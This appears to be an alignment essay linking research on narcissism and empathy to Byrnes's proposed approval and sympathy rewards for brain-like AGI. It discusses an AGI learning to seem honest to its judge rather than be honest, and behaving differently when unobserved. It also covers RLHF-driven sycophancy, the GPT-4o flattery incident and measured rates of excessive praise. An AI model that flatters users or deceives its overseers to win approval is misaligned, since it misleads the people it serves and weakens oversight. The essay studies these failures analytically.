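*Moving narcissus* (Hepper, Hart and Sedikides, 2014) reports something close to this test. Its first study confirmed that narcissistic people felt less empathy for a person described in a short text. The difference came from what the paper calls the maladaptive parts of narcissism: entitlement, exploitativeness and exhibitionism. Exhibitionism is a desire for attention, so this result separates low empathy from the need for an audience less cleanly than Burgmer and colleagues' result does.

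In the second study, participants watched a video about a woman in distress. The researchers asked some to take her perspective and others to imagine they were watching at home. The University of Surrey's *Psychology research breakthrough suggests narcissists are capable of empathy* reports that high scorers felt more empathy when they took her perspective. Low scorers felt about the same either way, which suggests they were taking her perspective without being told to.

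Participants might have reported more empathy because the instruction made it obvious what the researchers wanted. The third study addressed this by measuring heart rate, which is harder to fake and tends to rise when people respond to someone else's distress. Pacific Standard's *Narcissists Are Capable of Empathy After All* reports that 88 undergraduates listened to someone describe a painful break-up. High scorers had lower heart rates than other participants when they weren't given the perspective-taking instruction, but the difference disappeared among those high in maladaptive narcissism when they were.

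These results suggest that narcissistic people give some weight to other people's feelings, since imagining a stranger's break-up affected their pulse. Hepper and colleagues conclude that narcissistic people's low empathy is not due to inability, and the results best fit an explanation based on attention.

However, a faster heartbeat could be a sign of discomfort rather than concern, and a person who feels uncomfortable may want to leave rather than help. The British Psychological Society notes that the samples were fairly small and mostly students, that all the scenarios involved romantic relationships, and that nobody tested whether participants became more helpful. In a later review, Hart, Hepper and Sedikides (2018) argue that narcissistic people are capable of empathy and can change. They also argue that narcissistic people have no reason to restrain antisocial behaviour unless they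 take the other person's perspective and feel what that person feels. This second claim goes beyond the experiments, which measured feelings and not behaviour.

### Newer work on attention and motivation

Lack of attention does not seem to fully explain why narcissistic people feel less concern for others. In Shahri and colleagues' experiment, the students had to rate each speaker's emotions one by one, which required some attention to those emotions, but high scorers still reported less concern. Judging how sad someone is may engage people less than imagining being in her situation, but the result suggests that k can be fairly high without producing the usual amount of concern.

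In *Automatic imitation is reduced in narcissists but only in egocentric perspective-takers*, Bukowski and Samson (2021) tested attention to others at a more basic level. Participants lifted one of two fingers according to a number on a screen, while a hand on the screen lifted either the same finger or the other one. People are usually slower when the hand lifts the other finger, because they tend to copy it. A small early study had reported that narcissistic people copied less, as if they paid less attention to others.

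Bukowski and Samson found no such relationship across their 97 participants. It appeared only among people who, in a separate task, had done much better at reporting what they could see themselves than what another person could see. Self-absorbed attention may therefore describe only some narcissistic people. But this result comes from one subgroup, and the researchers had not registered their analyses in advance, so it needs repeating.

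Other experiments point to motives that compete with concern. Burgmer and colleagues asked 381 adults to write about either a time they had trusted someone or a time they had distrusted someone, then fill in an empathy questionnaire. After writing about distrust, each extra point of rivalry was associated with an empathy score .477 points lower. After writing about trust, the difference was .216 points. The writing task was unrelated to the empathy questions and didn't direct attention to anyone's suffering. Burgmer and colleagues think that trust makes other people seem less threatening, which lets a rivalrous person feel for them.

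This result fits the idea that concern is present but outweighed. It could also mean that a competing motive makes people avoid paying attention when empathy feels risky. The experiment had no neutral condition, so trust may have raised empathy among rivalrous people or distrust may have lowered it. Participants also only described themselves, so recalling trust may have made them want to seem warmer.

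Marcoux and colleagues, as summarised by Bilotta and colleagues, found similar physiological evidence. Narcissistic men with strong psychopathic traits showed heightened brain responses when they watched someone in pain, but didn't report feeling distressed. Marcoux and colleagues took this to mean the men could register suffering and were motivated to disregard it. The men's psychopathic traits make it hard to know how far this applies to narcissism in general.

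PsyPost's *Empathy priming unexpectedly increases rape myth acceptance among men with heightened narcissism* reports an experiment in which men high in narcissism endorsed more false beliefs about rape after a prompt meant to evoke empathy. If these men only needed their attention drawn to others' feelings, the prompt should have reduced their endorsement of those beliefs. They may have felt accused and become defensive.

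The kind of imagining may matter too. According to PsyPost, Esther Kang, a consumer psychologist, and her colleagues found in four studies of charitable giving that narcissistic people could be generous when they could easily imagine themselves in the recipient's situation. This provides some evidence about behaviour, which Hepper and colleagues lacked, but it doesn't clearly show concern for others, since a donor who imagines himself hungry may be responding mainly to his own imagined hunger.

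Together, the experiments count against the idea that narcissistic people give no weight to others' feelings. They don't settle whether inattention or competing motives matter more, and the answer probably varies between people. Competing motives could work through Byrnes's rewards concerning enemies. If rivalrous people see even their friends partly as enemies, pleasure in their friends' suffering would cancel some of their sympathy, and recalling trust would weaken this effect. This is speculative, and it wouldn't apply to an AGI built without those rewards, as Byrnes proposes.

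### What each explanation predicts for a machine

The same three explanations could apply to an AGI that failed to help people. A designer could try to distinguish them by giving the AGI chances to help someone when it believed its judge would never find out, both with and without a prompt to consider the person's suffering.

If the machine gave suffering no weight, it might describe the person's situation accurately and in detail but do nothing about it, with or without the prompt. If the problem was inattention, it should help once the prompt drew its attention to the suffering. If it had concern but wanted approval more, it should help even without the prompt, because no approval would be at stake, but it would fail when helping meant displeasing the judge.

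Testing the machine while the judge watched would be much less informative, because all three versions might help, and the version that gave suffering no weight would have good reason to sound moved by it.

The machine in the hypothesis has almost no Sympathy Reward, so unless it learned concern some other way, it would not care about other people's suffering. The human experiments suggest that most narcissistic people already have some concern for others, which is why an instruction to imagine someone's pain can affect them. The same instruction would help the machine understand the person's pain more clearly, but would give it no new reason to relieve that pain.

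## How an approval reward would work in a brain-like AGI

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a brain circuit that would produce both Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward in people. Byrnes thinks programmers might build something like it into a brain-like AGI. This is a problem for the analogy with narcissism. If one circuit produces both rewards, a person in whom it is strong should crave admiration and also care a lot about other people.

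### The circuit, step by step

Take the friend with the bad novel again. You look up from the last page and she catches your eye.

Innate detectors in your brainstem first respond to a person's face, voice or way of walking and switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A learned predictor can switch on the same flag when you are only thinking about the person, much as someone afraid of spiders gets nervous on hearing that one is behind them.

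Next, your brain briefly simulates how she feels. This step is the hardest to explain, because your knowledge of your friend consists of patterns of neural activity learned during your lifetime, and your genes can't specify in advance which pattern will mean "she is pleased". *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2022) calls this the symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes proposes that the brain learns from its own feelings and applies what it learns to other people. While you attend to your own body, a predictor learns to link your concept of feeling pleased with actual pleasure. When the flag comes on, your attention leaves your body for a fraction of a second. If the concept of feeling pleased becomes active then, the cause is probably your friend's smile, not your own state. The predictor responds anyway, and because the flag is on, the hard-wired circuitry treats the response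 as a sign of her pleasure.

This simulation is much quicker than ordinary empathy, it is involuntary, and it doesn't require you to share the feeling. The same simulation could also be involved in envy. It conveys only feelings, so the circuit can't react directly to what your friend is thinking.

A friend-or-enemy setting then makes the signal positive or negative. Another person's pleasure is rewarding if your brain classes them as a friend and unpleasant if it classes them as an enemy. Finally, the signal's strength depends on physiological arousal, which here means a split-second jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake. You may like your neighbour and your manager equally, but your manager's frown affects you more.

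Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram. A simplified product, which is not his own, summarises it:

social reward = p × f × A × v

Here p is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and A is arousal. As before, v is how good the other person seems to feel.

Nothing in this product stands for whether she is thinking about you. Byrnes argues that the brain doesn't need a separate component for that. Eye contact triggers the detectors strongly and raises arousal, and someone who makes eye contact with you is almost always thinking about you. The same is true when she turns to face you or says "hey". The circuit is therefore most active at the moments when her feelings are likely to be about you. The two rewards differ only in the arousal term:

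Sympathy Reward = p × f × A₀ × v

Approval Reward = p × f × A₁ × v

A₀ is your arousal when her attention is elsewhere, and A₁ is your arousal when it is on you. For a friend, with f set to 1, the weight s in the earlier formula is A₀, and a is A₁ − A₀, the extra arousal from having her attention.

### Which parts are hypothetical

Some of the background is well established. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) reports that the brain's reward system responds to being liked much as it does to material rewards. This finding doesn't show how the brain computes the reward. Rodent studies have also found small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that control innate social behaviour.

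The circuit is a hypothesis, and nobody has located the flag or the friend-or-enemy setting in the brain. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, and fairly confident about the brief simulation. He calls the circuit built from them much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". In *Act-based approval-directed agents* (Byrnes, 2026), he still calls Approval Reward a "hypothesized component" of the brain's reward function.

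The animal evidence is inconclusive. Rats will free a trapped rat if they are friendly towards it, which looks like sympathy whose sign depends on whether the other rat is a friend or an enemy. But Byrnes points out that a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding without simulating its feelings. He suggests looking for the flag by finding a face detector in the brainstem and tracing where its neurons send their signals.

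*Social drives 1* acknowledges that the brain could equally well have several separate circuits for these social behaviours. If it does, narcissism is easier to explain, since one circuit could be strong and another weak. The AGI half of the analogy depends less on the neuroscience, because programmers could write the product into a reward function even if no human brain computes it.

### Reward from imagined approval

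Suppose someone you admire makes an odd remark at lunch, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment. You feel good at that moment, although she has gone home and nothing around you has changed.

Byrnes explains this in terms of where the brain generalises from experience. If a reward function gave a negative signal only when a spider was in view, you could end the punishment by closing your eyes, and you would soon learn that a spider you can't see is harmless. He argues that the brain prevents this by placing a learned predictor before the reward signal. Believing that a spider is nearby then produces a real negative reward, so you keep avoiding it.

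The same arrangement lets imagined approval produce real Approval Reward, though less than a friend's actual smile would. Byrnes bases his account of pride and self-image on this mechanism. He guesses that some people think about how they look to others 10,000 times a day.

An AGI would not automatically work this way, because most reinforcement learning systems don't generate rewards by thinking. If programmers left the predictor out, the AGI would receive Approval Reward only from reactions it observed, so it would have less reason than a person to act as its judge would like when the judge wasn't there.

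### Credit, liking and norms

In Byrnes's account, a desire forms around whatever idea was active just before a reward, so one reward signal can produce several desires. If your manager smiles because you fixed her spreadsheet, you learn to want credit and avoid blame. If she smiles because she is glad to see you, you learn to want people to like and admire you. If she smiles because you do things the way she thinks is right, you learn to follow her norms.

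People absorb norms more readily from some people than from others. Byrnes's example is that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, or deliberately annoy them. What a person learns to value therefore depends a good deal on whose approval matters to them.

Some writers think prestige is the real goal behind all of this. On that view, you enjoy bringing someone good news because she will think more highly of you later. Byrnes thinks you mostly look forward to her pleasure when she hears it, and the prestige is a by-product. He considers the dispute minor because both accounts predict nearly the same behaviour in people. The difference could matter more in a very capable machine, because an agent that wanted lasting prestige would have a reason to plan far ahead to secure it.

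Approval Reward explains following norms better than it explains enforcing them. A reader objected that punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes agreed and proposed that punishment begins with ordinary anger at people who get in our way. An AGI without the enemy-related rewards would lack that starting point, though it could still learn from people that punishing offenders wins approval.

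### The conjecture about sociopathy

Byrnes uses the arousal term to explain two clinical conditions. He thinks that people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder fall into two groups, one that basically has an anger disorder and one that has unusually low arousal. He considers the second group to be the people popularly called sociopaths. Because arousal multiplies the whole circuit, low arousal would weaken both social rewards but leave hunger and most other drives at their normal strength.

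He uses this to explain why sociopaths readily appeal for pity. Pity is useful to them, and with little or no Approval Reward, they have no reason to mind how asking for it makes them look.

The conjecture also fits the meta-analysis by Shukla and Upadhyay, in which psychopathy was more strongly associated with low affective empathy than narcissism was. But it is hard to reconcile with another possibility Byrnes has raised, that arousal makes all good things seem better and all bad things seem worse, not only social ones. If so, low arousal should also dull the pleasure of a meal, but the explanation of sociopathy works only if arousal acts mainly on the social circuit.

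### The conjecture about NPD

Byrnes guesses that people with narcissistic personality disorder have an unusually strong arousal response to another person's attention, such as eye contact. This would strengthen Approval Reward, and he thinks the other major symptoms follow from that.

The words "when they receive someone's attention" are essential. The table uses invented numbers to compare five people who differ only in arousal.

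| Pattern of arousal | Attention elsewhere (A₀) | Attention on you (A₁) | A₁ ÷ A₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Low throughout | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| High throughout | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| High only when receiving attention | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Low except when receiving attention | 0.2 | 3 | 15 |

The second row is Byrnes's sociopath. The third row shows that generally strong arousal can't account for narcissism, because it doubles sympathy along with the desire for approval, which would make this person more compassionate than average.

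The fourth row, his conjecture about NPD, produces a strong need for admiration but leaves sympathy at its normal level. This roughly matches research on the trait, which suggests that people high in narcissism have only slightly less affective empathy than others. It fits patients with NPD less well, because several studies report that their affective empathy is clearly impaired.

There are two ways to fill this gap within the model. One is inattention. Someone who gets most of their social reward from being noticed may learn to watch for people who notice them and overlook everyone else. They would still feel sympathy when something directed their attention to another person's distress, as in the perspective-taking experiments by Hepper and colleagues.

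*Neuroscience of human social instincts* illustrates the other possibility, the last row of the table, with an imaginary person called Phoebe. She hardly reacts when she sees someone out of the corner of her eye or hears a distant voice, but she does react when someone looks at her or speaks to her. As a result, when other people's feelings affect her, they are mostly feelings about her, and her drive for admiration becomes strong relative to her compassion. Byrnes doesn't present Phoebe as a case of NPD, but her pattern produces the reduced concern for others that his conjecture about the disorder leaves unexplained.

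Strong arousal throughout could also reduce concern indirectly. If you find other people's suffering unbearable, you may learn to shut it out. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. You might pick up one wrapper, but you would walk somewhere else if someone had emptied a skip onto the grass. He offered this idea while speculating about one person's history, not as a theory of narcissism. If it is right, narcissistic people should show strong distress when they can't look away, whereas Phoebe should show little.

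Existing measurements don't distinguish these possibilities well. In Hepper and colleagues' experiment, uninstructed high scorers had low heart rates, as one would expect of Phoebe. However, *The Compassionate Instinct* (Keltner, 2004) reports that heart rate falls below its usual level when people feel compassion, so a low heart rate could indicate either indifference or concern. Pupil size would be a better measure, because it follows arousal within about a second. Researchers could compare narcissistic people's pupil size when someone looks at them with their pupil size when they see someone in distress who is looking elsewhere.

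The product also breaks down at high arousal. Byrnes thinks that very strong arousal is unpleasant in itself, so a person who reacted strongly enough to attention would start avoiding it. He connects this avoidance with autism, not NPD. This leaves vulnerable narcissism without a clear place in the model, since vulnerable narcissists badly want recognition but often withdraw from it. Byrnes has said he doesn't know what to make of the distinction between grandiose and vulnerable narcissism.

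### Building the rewards into a machine

A programmer could separate the two rewards without relying on arousal. The code could multiply a person's apparent feelings by one number when she is addressing the AGI and by another when she isn't, and either number could be zero. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly describes Byrnes's programme as working out how the innate social drives operate, editing them, and installing the edited version in an AGI.

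In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he lists three ingredients that this would require.

The first is a set of concepts for human feelings that the programmers' code can identify inside the AGI. Byrnes considers three ways to get them:

- The AGI could have human-like emotions of its own and learn the concepts from those, as he thinks people do.
- It could watch a great deal of video of people and form its own concepts of their feelings, which programmers would then find and label.
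- Programmers could write the concepts by hand. Byrnes doubts that this makes sense, because most of the work lies in connecting a feeling to all the sights, sounds and situations that go with it, and the AGI would have to learn those connections.

He leans towards the second approach, but it presents a dilemma. If programmers keep updating the AGI with newly labelled examples, it will eventually reach unfamiliar situations in which the labels don't match what the programmers meant. If they stop, the AGI's concepts will change as it keeps learning, and the old labels will no longer mean what they did.

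The first approach has a different difficulty. Byrnes wants to leave spite out of an AGI, but a machine that recognises feelings by comparing them with its own might not recognise spite in others unless it had some. He suggests an AGI might need a very small amount, perhaps only during training.

The second ingredient is to get the AGI to use these concepts when it meets or thinks about people. Byrnes would copy how this works in humans, using detectors for faces and speech to direct the AGI's attention to a person and how she feels. Ordinary machine learning can already produce such detectors. He would also make paying attention to people at least slightly rewarding, since an AGI that ignored people would never receive either social reward.

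The third ingredient is to make the concepts trigger reward, which Byrnes suggests doing through videos and interaction with live people. Watching videos can produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody in the videos is thinking about the AGI. Approval Reward requires live people, who might, for example, ask the AGI to solve a problem and say "great!" when it succeeds.

If this is right, developers could create the narcissistic imbalance by accident, without choosing to set Sympathy Reward to zero. Suppose they skipped the videos and trained the AGI's social behaviour entirely in conversations with its users. Nearly every human feeling it encountered during training would come from someone addressing it at the time. The AGI would be in Phoebe's position, and its desires would form mainly around approval.

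### Whose approval counts

In people, arousal largely determines whose approval matters. Byrnes once thought we want approval from those we admire, but he now thinks we want it from people who seem important to us, whether or not we admire them. He gives the example of his nine-year-old, who constantly tries to impress his parents but didn't care at all about a four-year-old who idolised him.

An AGI would not grow up with parents or worry about a manager, so its programmers would have to specify its judges. Otherwise, human approval might matter very little to it. Byrnes thinks the choice would be technically simple. A video classifier could recognise particular people, and the reward function could respond only to them. In the product, A would be high for the chosen judges and close to zero for everyone else. He notes that parents have no such control over which friends their teenagers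 admire.

The choice of judge would affect what the AGI learned, because a judge who enjoys having her mistakes pointed out would reward different behaviour from one who resents it. But choosing the judge doesn't determine which of that judge's preferences the AGI will learn to satisfy. Suppose that Hugh, the judge in Byrnes's example, values honesty but also likes to feel clever. The programmers can make Hugh's approval rewarding, but they can't easily ensure that the AGI earns it through honesty.

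### Why appearing honest is easier to learn

Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. One reason he gives is that Hugh will sometimes approve of an honest answer and sometimes of a misleading one that he believes, so the rewarded occasions have only his expressed approval in common.

Suppose the AGI gives Hugh 100 answers. Ninety are honest and seem honest, five are honest but seem evasive, and five are dishonest but seem honest. Hugh approves of all the answers that seem honest and no others. Seeming honest predicts his approval correctly all 100 times, while being honest predicts it only 90 times. Since desires persist only as long as they predict reward, the desire to seem honest is more likely to persist than the desire to be honest.

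The other part of the argument is that the AGI would learn the concept of how it comes across to Hugh early, before the concept of sincerity, and would use that first concept often. A brain-like AGI constantly learns to predict what will happen next, and knowing how it comes across to Hugh helps it predict his next expression or remark. Once it knows how its statement sounded, knowing whether the statement was sincere improves the prediction much less.

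Even an AGI with a perfectly clear idea of honesty would get more reward by preferring the answers that seemed honest to Hugh. This holds even though honesty may be the easier concept, because the AGI can compare what it says with what it believes but has to guess how it looks to Hugh.

The order in which the AGI learns these desires matters. If it learned honesty first and deceptive ways of winning approval later, programmers could stop updating its desires before the deceptive ones displaced the honest one, though Byrnes doubts that they would get the chance.

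He supports the claim by reasoning about how such a system would learn, and no experiment on a brain-like AGI can yet test it. The size of the problem would also depend on how well the judge could recognise honesty. If Hugh checked the answers and caught all five dishonest ones, honesty would predict his approval 95 times out of 100, and the AGI would have less to gain from misleading him. Hugh would still not reward the five honest answers that seemed evasive, or any honesty he could not recognise.

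## Why rewarding approval produces flattery

Suppose a woman plans to leave her job and open a café, and asks an AI system what it thinks of her business plan. The plan leaves out staff wages, so the café would lose money from its first month. The system could point this out, discuss everything except the wages, or call the plan brilliant. The table gives invented numbers for her approval of each answer when she reads it, out of 10, and for its effect on her welfare over the next few years.

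| Answer | Immediate approval | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Candid criticism | 4 | +6 |
| Leaving out the flaw | 7 | −1 |
| Flattery | 8 | −6 |

An agent whose only reward is her approval will flatter her. It does not aim to harm her, because her welfare (the last column) does not affect its choice. It would choose the same answer whether flattery lowered her welfare by 600 points or raised it. Compared with leaving out the flaw, flattery earns the agent one more point of approval and leaves her welfare five points lower.

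The outcome also depends on her, because the same agent would be candid if she gave candid criticism a 9. Rewarding approval therefore produces flattery only to the extent that people prefer it, and researchers can measure whether people prefer it from language models.

### How RLHF amplifies agreement

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers highly, and the language model learns to agree more.

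Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for its truthfulness and other qualities. Others found that sycophancy often increased after RLHF, but it was unclear when and why training would amplify agreement rather than accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the condition under which this happens.

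Take a prompt that contains a false belief, such as the café plan. Before reward training, a share p of the model's answers go along with the belief and the rest correct it. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising the model for drifting far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

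Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ its average over the correcting answers. After training,

new share = p × M₁ ÷ (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

Subtracting the original share p gives

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) ÷ (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

As long as the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects, every factor here except M₁ − M₀ is positive, so sycophancy increases exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀. When training optimizes only weakly for reward (small β), e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the condition becomes that agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones.

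The factor p × (1 − p) also matters, because training has very little agreement to amplify when a model almost never goes along with a false belief.

Average reward scores can be misleading when training optimizes strongly for reward, because e^(βr) grows so quickly that a few answers with very high scores dominate. A reward model might score corrections higher on average but give enormous scores to a few flattering answers. Optimizing weakly for its scores would reduce sycophancy, but optimizing strongly could increase it.

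The next table applies the same rule to the café. It assumes that the reward model has learned the woman's approval exactly and the language model starts out candid half the time. Percentages are rounded.

| | Before training | Gentle training (β = 0.5) | Hard training (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid criticism | 50% | 15% | under 1% |
| Leaving out the flaw | 30% | 40% | 17% |
| Flattery | 20% | 44% | 83% |
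| Average approval | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Average change in welfare | +1.5 | −2.2 | −5.1 |

A developer who tracked only approval would see steady improvement.

### Where the bias comes from

The most common kind of reward model assumes that the difference between two answers' scores determines how often raters prefer one to the other:

difference in scores = log(P ÷ (1 − P))

P is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. The difference is 0 if raters have no preference, about 0.4 if they choose the first answer 60% of the time, and about 2.9 if they choose it 95% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward model favours agreement if this difference is positive on average across pairs in which the first answer agrees with the user and the second corrects her. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can match the raters' preferences.

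Raters can prefer most agreeing answers to a correcting one, yet agreement can still end up with the lower average score. Suppose raters compare one correcting answer with ten agreeing ones. Nine of the agreeing answers each win 55% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, wins 5% of the time. If each answer's score is its log-odds of beating the correcting answer, the agreeing answers average (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) ÷ 10, or about −0.11, against 0 for the correcting answer. Correction scores higher because the strong rejection of the absurd answer outweighs the nine mild preferences for agreement.

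Raters might prefer agreement because it seems supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is therefore strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This matters for Approval Reward because an AGI's judge would often be the person it was talking to. The woman with the café plan is a worse judge of it than a stranger, since she has already overlooked the wages.

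To test how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a user's wrong guess to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

Correction therefore scored higher on most questions, and these reward models did not simply equate agreement with quality. But when the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, generating more answers increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased it on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version without it. All of these questions had known answers, so the results are weaker evidence about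 business plans or personal advice, where a rater can't look up the truth.

The same algebra suggests a repair: subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. In the café example with gentle training, a penalty of about 3.5 points for hiding the flaw would bring candid answers back to 50%. It would not raise them further, because Shapira and colleagues chose the smallest change that stops training from making sycophancy worse. Developers would also need an automatic detector of agreement, and a model trained to score well might learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

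### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

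A simple sum shows how harmless-looking changes can combine:

total reward = primary score + w × approval

Suppose the primary signal gives candid criticism of the café plan 9 points and flattery 4, while approval gives them 4 and 8 as before. With w at 1, candour wins 13 to 12. Raising w to 1.2 still leaves candour ahead, 13.8 to 13.6. Raising it by another 0.2, to 1.4, makes flattery win 15.2 to 14.6, but a developer who tested each increase separately, starting from 1, would have seen candour win both times.

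OpenAI's release process included no specific test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured whether people liked the answers.

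OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version, which took about a day. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval and may differ from users' welfare.

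The episode fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, and the thumbs signal came from the people who had written the prompts. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither account describes a test of removing only the thumbs signal.

### How much models flatter

Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model accepts a false statement or abandons a correct answer under pressure. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured flattery directly. They compared the praise in each answer with the praise the user deserved:

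excess praise = praise given − praise deserved

They counted negative results as zero. The praise a user deserved depended on how good the contribution was and how good it was expected to be from that user. Warm praise for a correct sum was appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. In another case, a model called a therapist's shallow moral argument thoughtful and well reasoned.

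GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 15.1% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of its responses on chemistry and 1.3% of those on economics, but in 41.9% of those on moral reasoning. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Newer models released since then may have different rates.

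The hypothesis would predict this difference if flattery is most common where people can't easily check the answer. A café plan is more like a moral argument than a chemistry question. But there may be less to praise in a chemistry answer because it is either right or wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured finished models, so their rates can't show how much of the flattery came from training on approval.

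The rates depend on a judgement about how much praise is too much, and people differ on this even though they recognise excessive praise. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 responses, and the team used some of these to calibrate the measure. Two experienced American schoolteachers then judged responses independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers agreed with each other at .58 and with the researchers at .45 on average.

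Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, studied how sycophancy comes across to people. In three studies, 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The resulting scale has eight items in three groups:

- **Uncritical agreement**, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning her assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness**, such as excessive flattery and trying to get into her good graces.
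- **Excitement**, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

The last two studies used chatbots that researchers had instructed to be either agreeable and flattering or challenging. Participants gave the flattering ones average scores of 4.09 and 3.94 out of 5, and the challenging ones 2.70 and 2.92. These scores show that the scale can distinguish the two kinds of chatbot, but not how sycophantic ordinary chatbots are.

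The three parts of sycophancy had different effects on how people saw the chatbot. This table gives their correlations with perceived empathy and trust in the two studies.

| Part of sycophancy | Perceived empathy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | .34 and .34 | −.01 and .02 |
| Obsequiousness | .09 and −.06 | −.26 and −.34 |
| Excitement | .45 and .45 | .24 and .25 |

Participants trusted an obsequious chatbot less, but they trusted an uncritical chatbot no less and found it more empathetic. If raters in training react the same way, RLHF would probably discourage obvious grovelling but not quiet agreement. But the participants were reading other people's conversations, and a café owner may find praise less obsequious when it is about her own café.

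There is also some evidence that models are sycophantic by default. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, for answers with a neutral level of sycophancy, and an AI judge found that these answers already leaned towards sycophancy. But each prompt paired a question with a description of the user and invited the answer that such a user would favour, so the model may lean less in ordinary use.

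### Approval-seeking or conflict avoidance

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" implies an intention to win favour, which the usual tests can't detect. A model that drops a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" might be trying to please the user, or its answers might just be unstable. Batzner and colleagues recommend more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests that don't measure how people perceive the behaviour.

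In *Gotta Catch them all* (July 2026), Jain, Yost and Abdullah examined the motive more directly by looking inside Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model trained to follow instructions. The model responded as four different characters to each of 948 situations in which someone is under pressure to agree, such as a manager asking an employee to approve a misleading report. Three characters were sycophantic: a charmer who agrees to gain social standing, a warm person who wants harmony, and an anxious person who gives in to avoid conflict. The fourth, a balanced and honest person, served as the neutral baseline.

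The researchers recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They checked which sycophantic character the neutral baseline most resembled, first in its activations and then in its written answers.

| Closest sycophantic character | Activations | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Warm person | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Anxious person | 84.7% | 20.8% |

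Jain and colleagues conclude that RLHF makes a model conflict-avoidant by default rather than approval-seeking, although its answers can look ingratiating. If they are right, training a model to use less flattering language might not change the underlying process.

The measurements support a weaker conclusion. The neutral baseline was closest to the anxious character but formed a separate group. Its answers were also much less sycophantic, scoring 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 for the anxious character. The researchers had told the model to play someone honest for this baseline, so it may not represent how the model behaves when nobody assigns it a character.

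The causal evidence is weakest for conflict avoidance. When the researchers added the main activation patterns for the charmer to a neutral run, they recovered 98% of the charmer's effect on the model's behaviour. The same procedure recovered 40% for the anxious character, and the results varied so much that the researchers call them unreliable. They studied only one model and didn't compare it with its pre-RLHF version, so they can't show that RLHF caused the pattern. They also warn against treating the three labels as the model's real motives.

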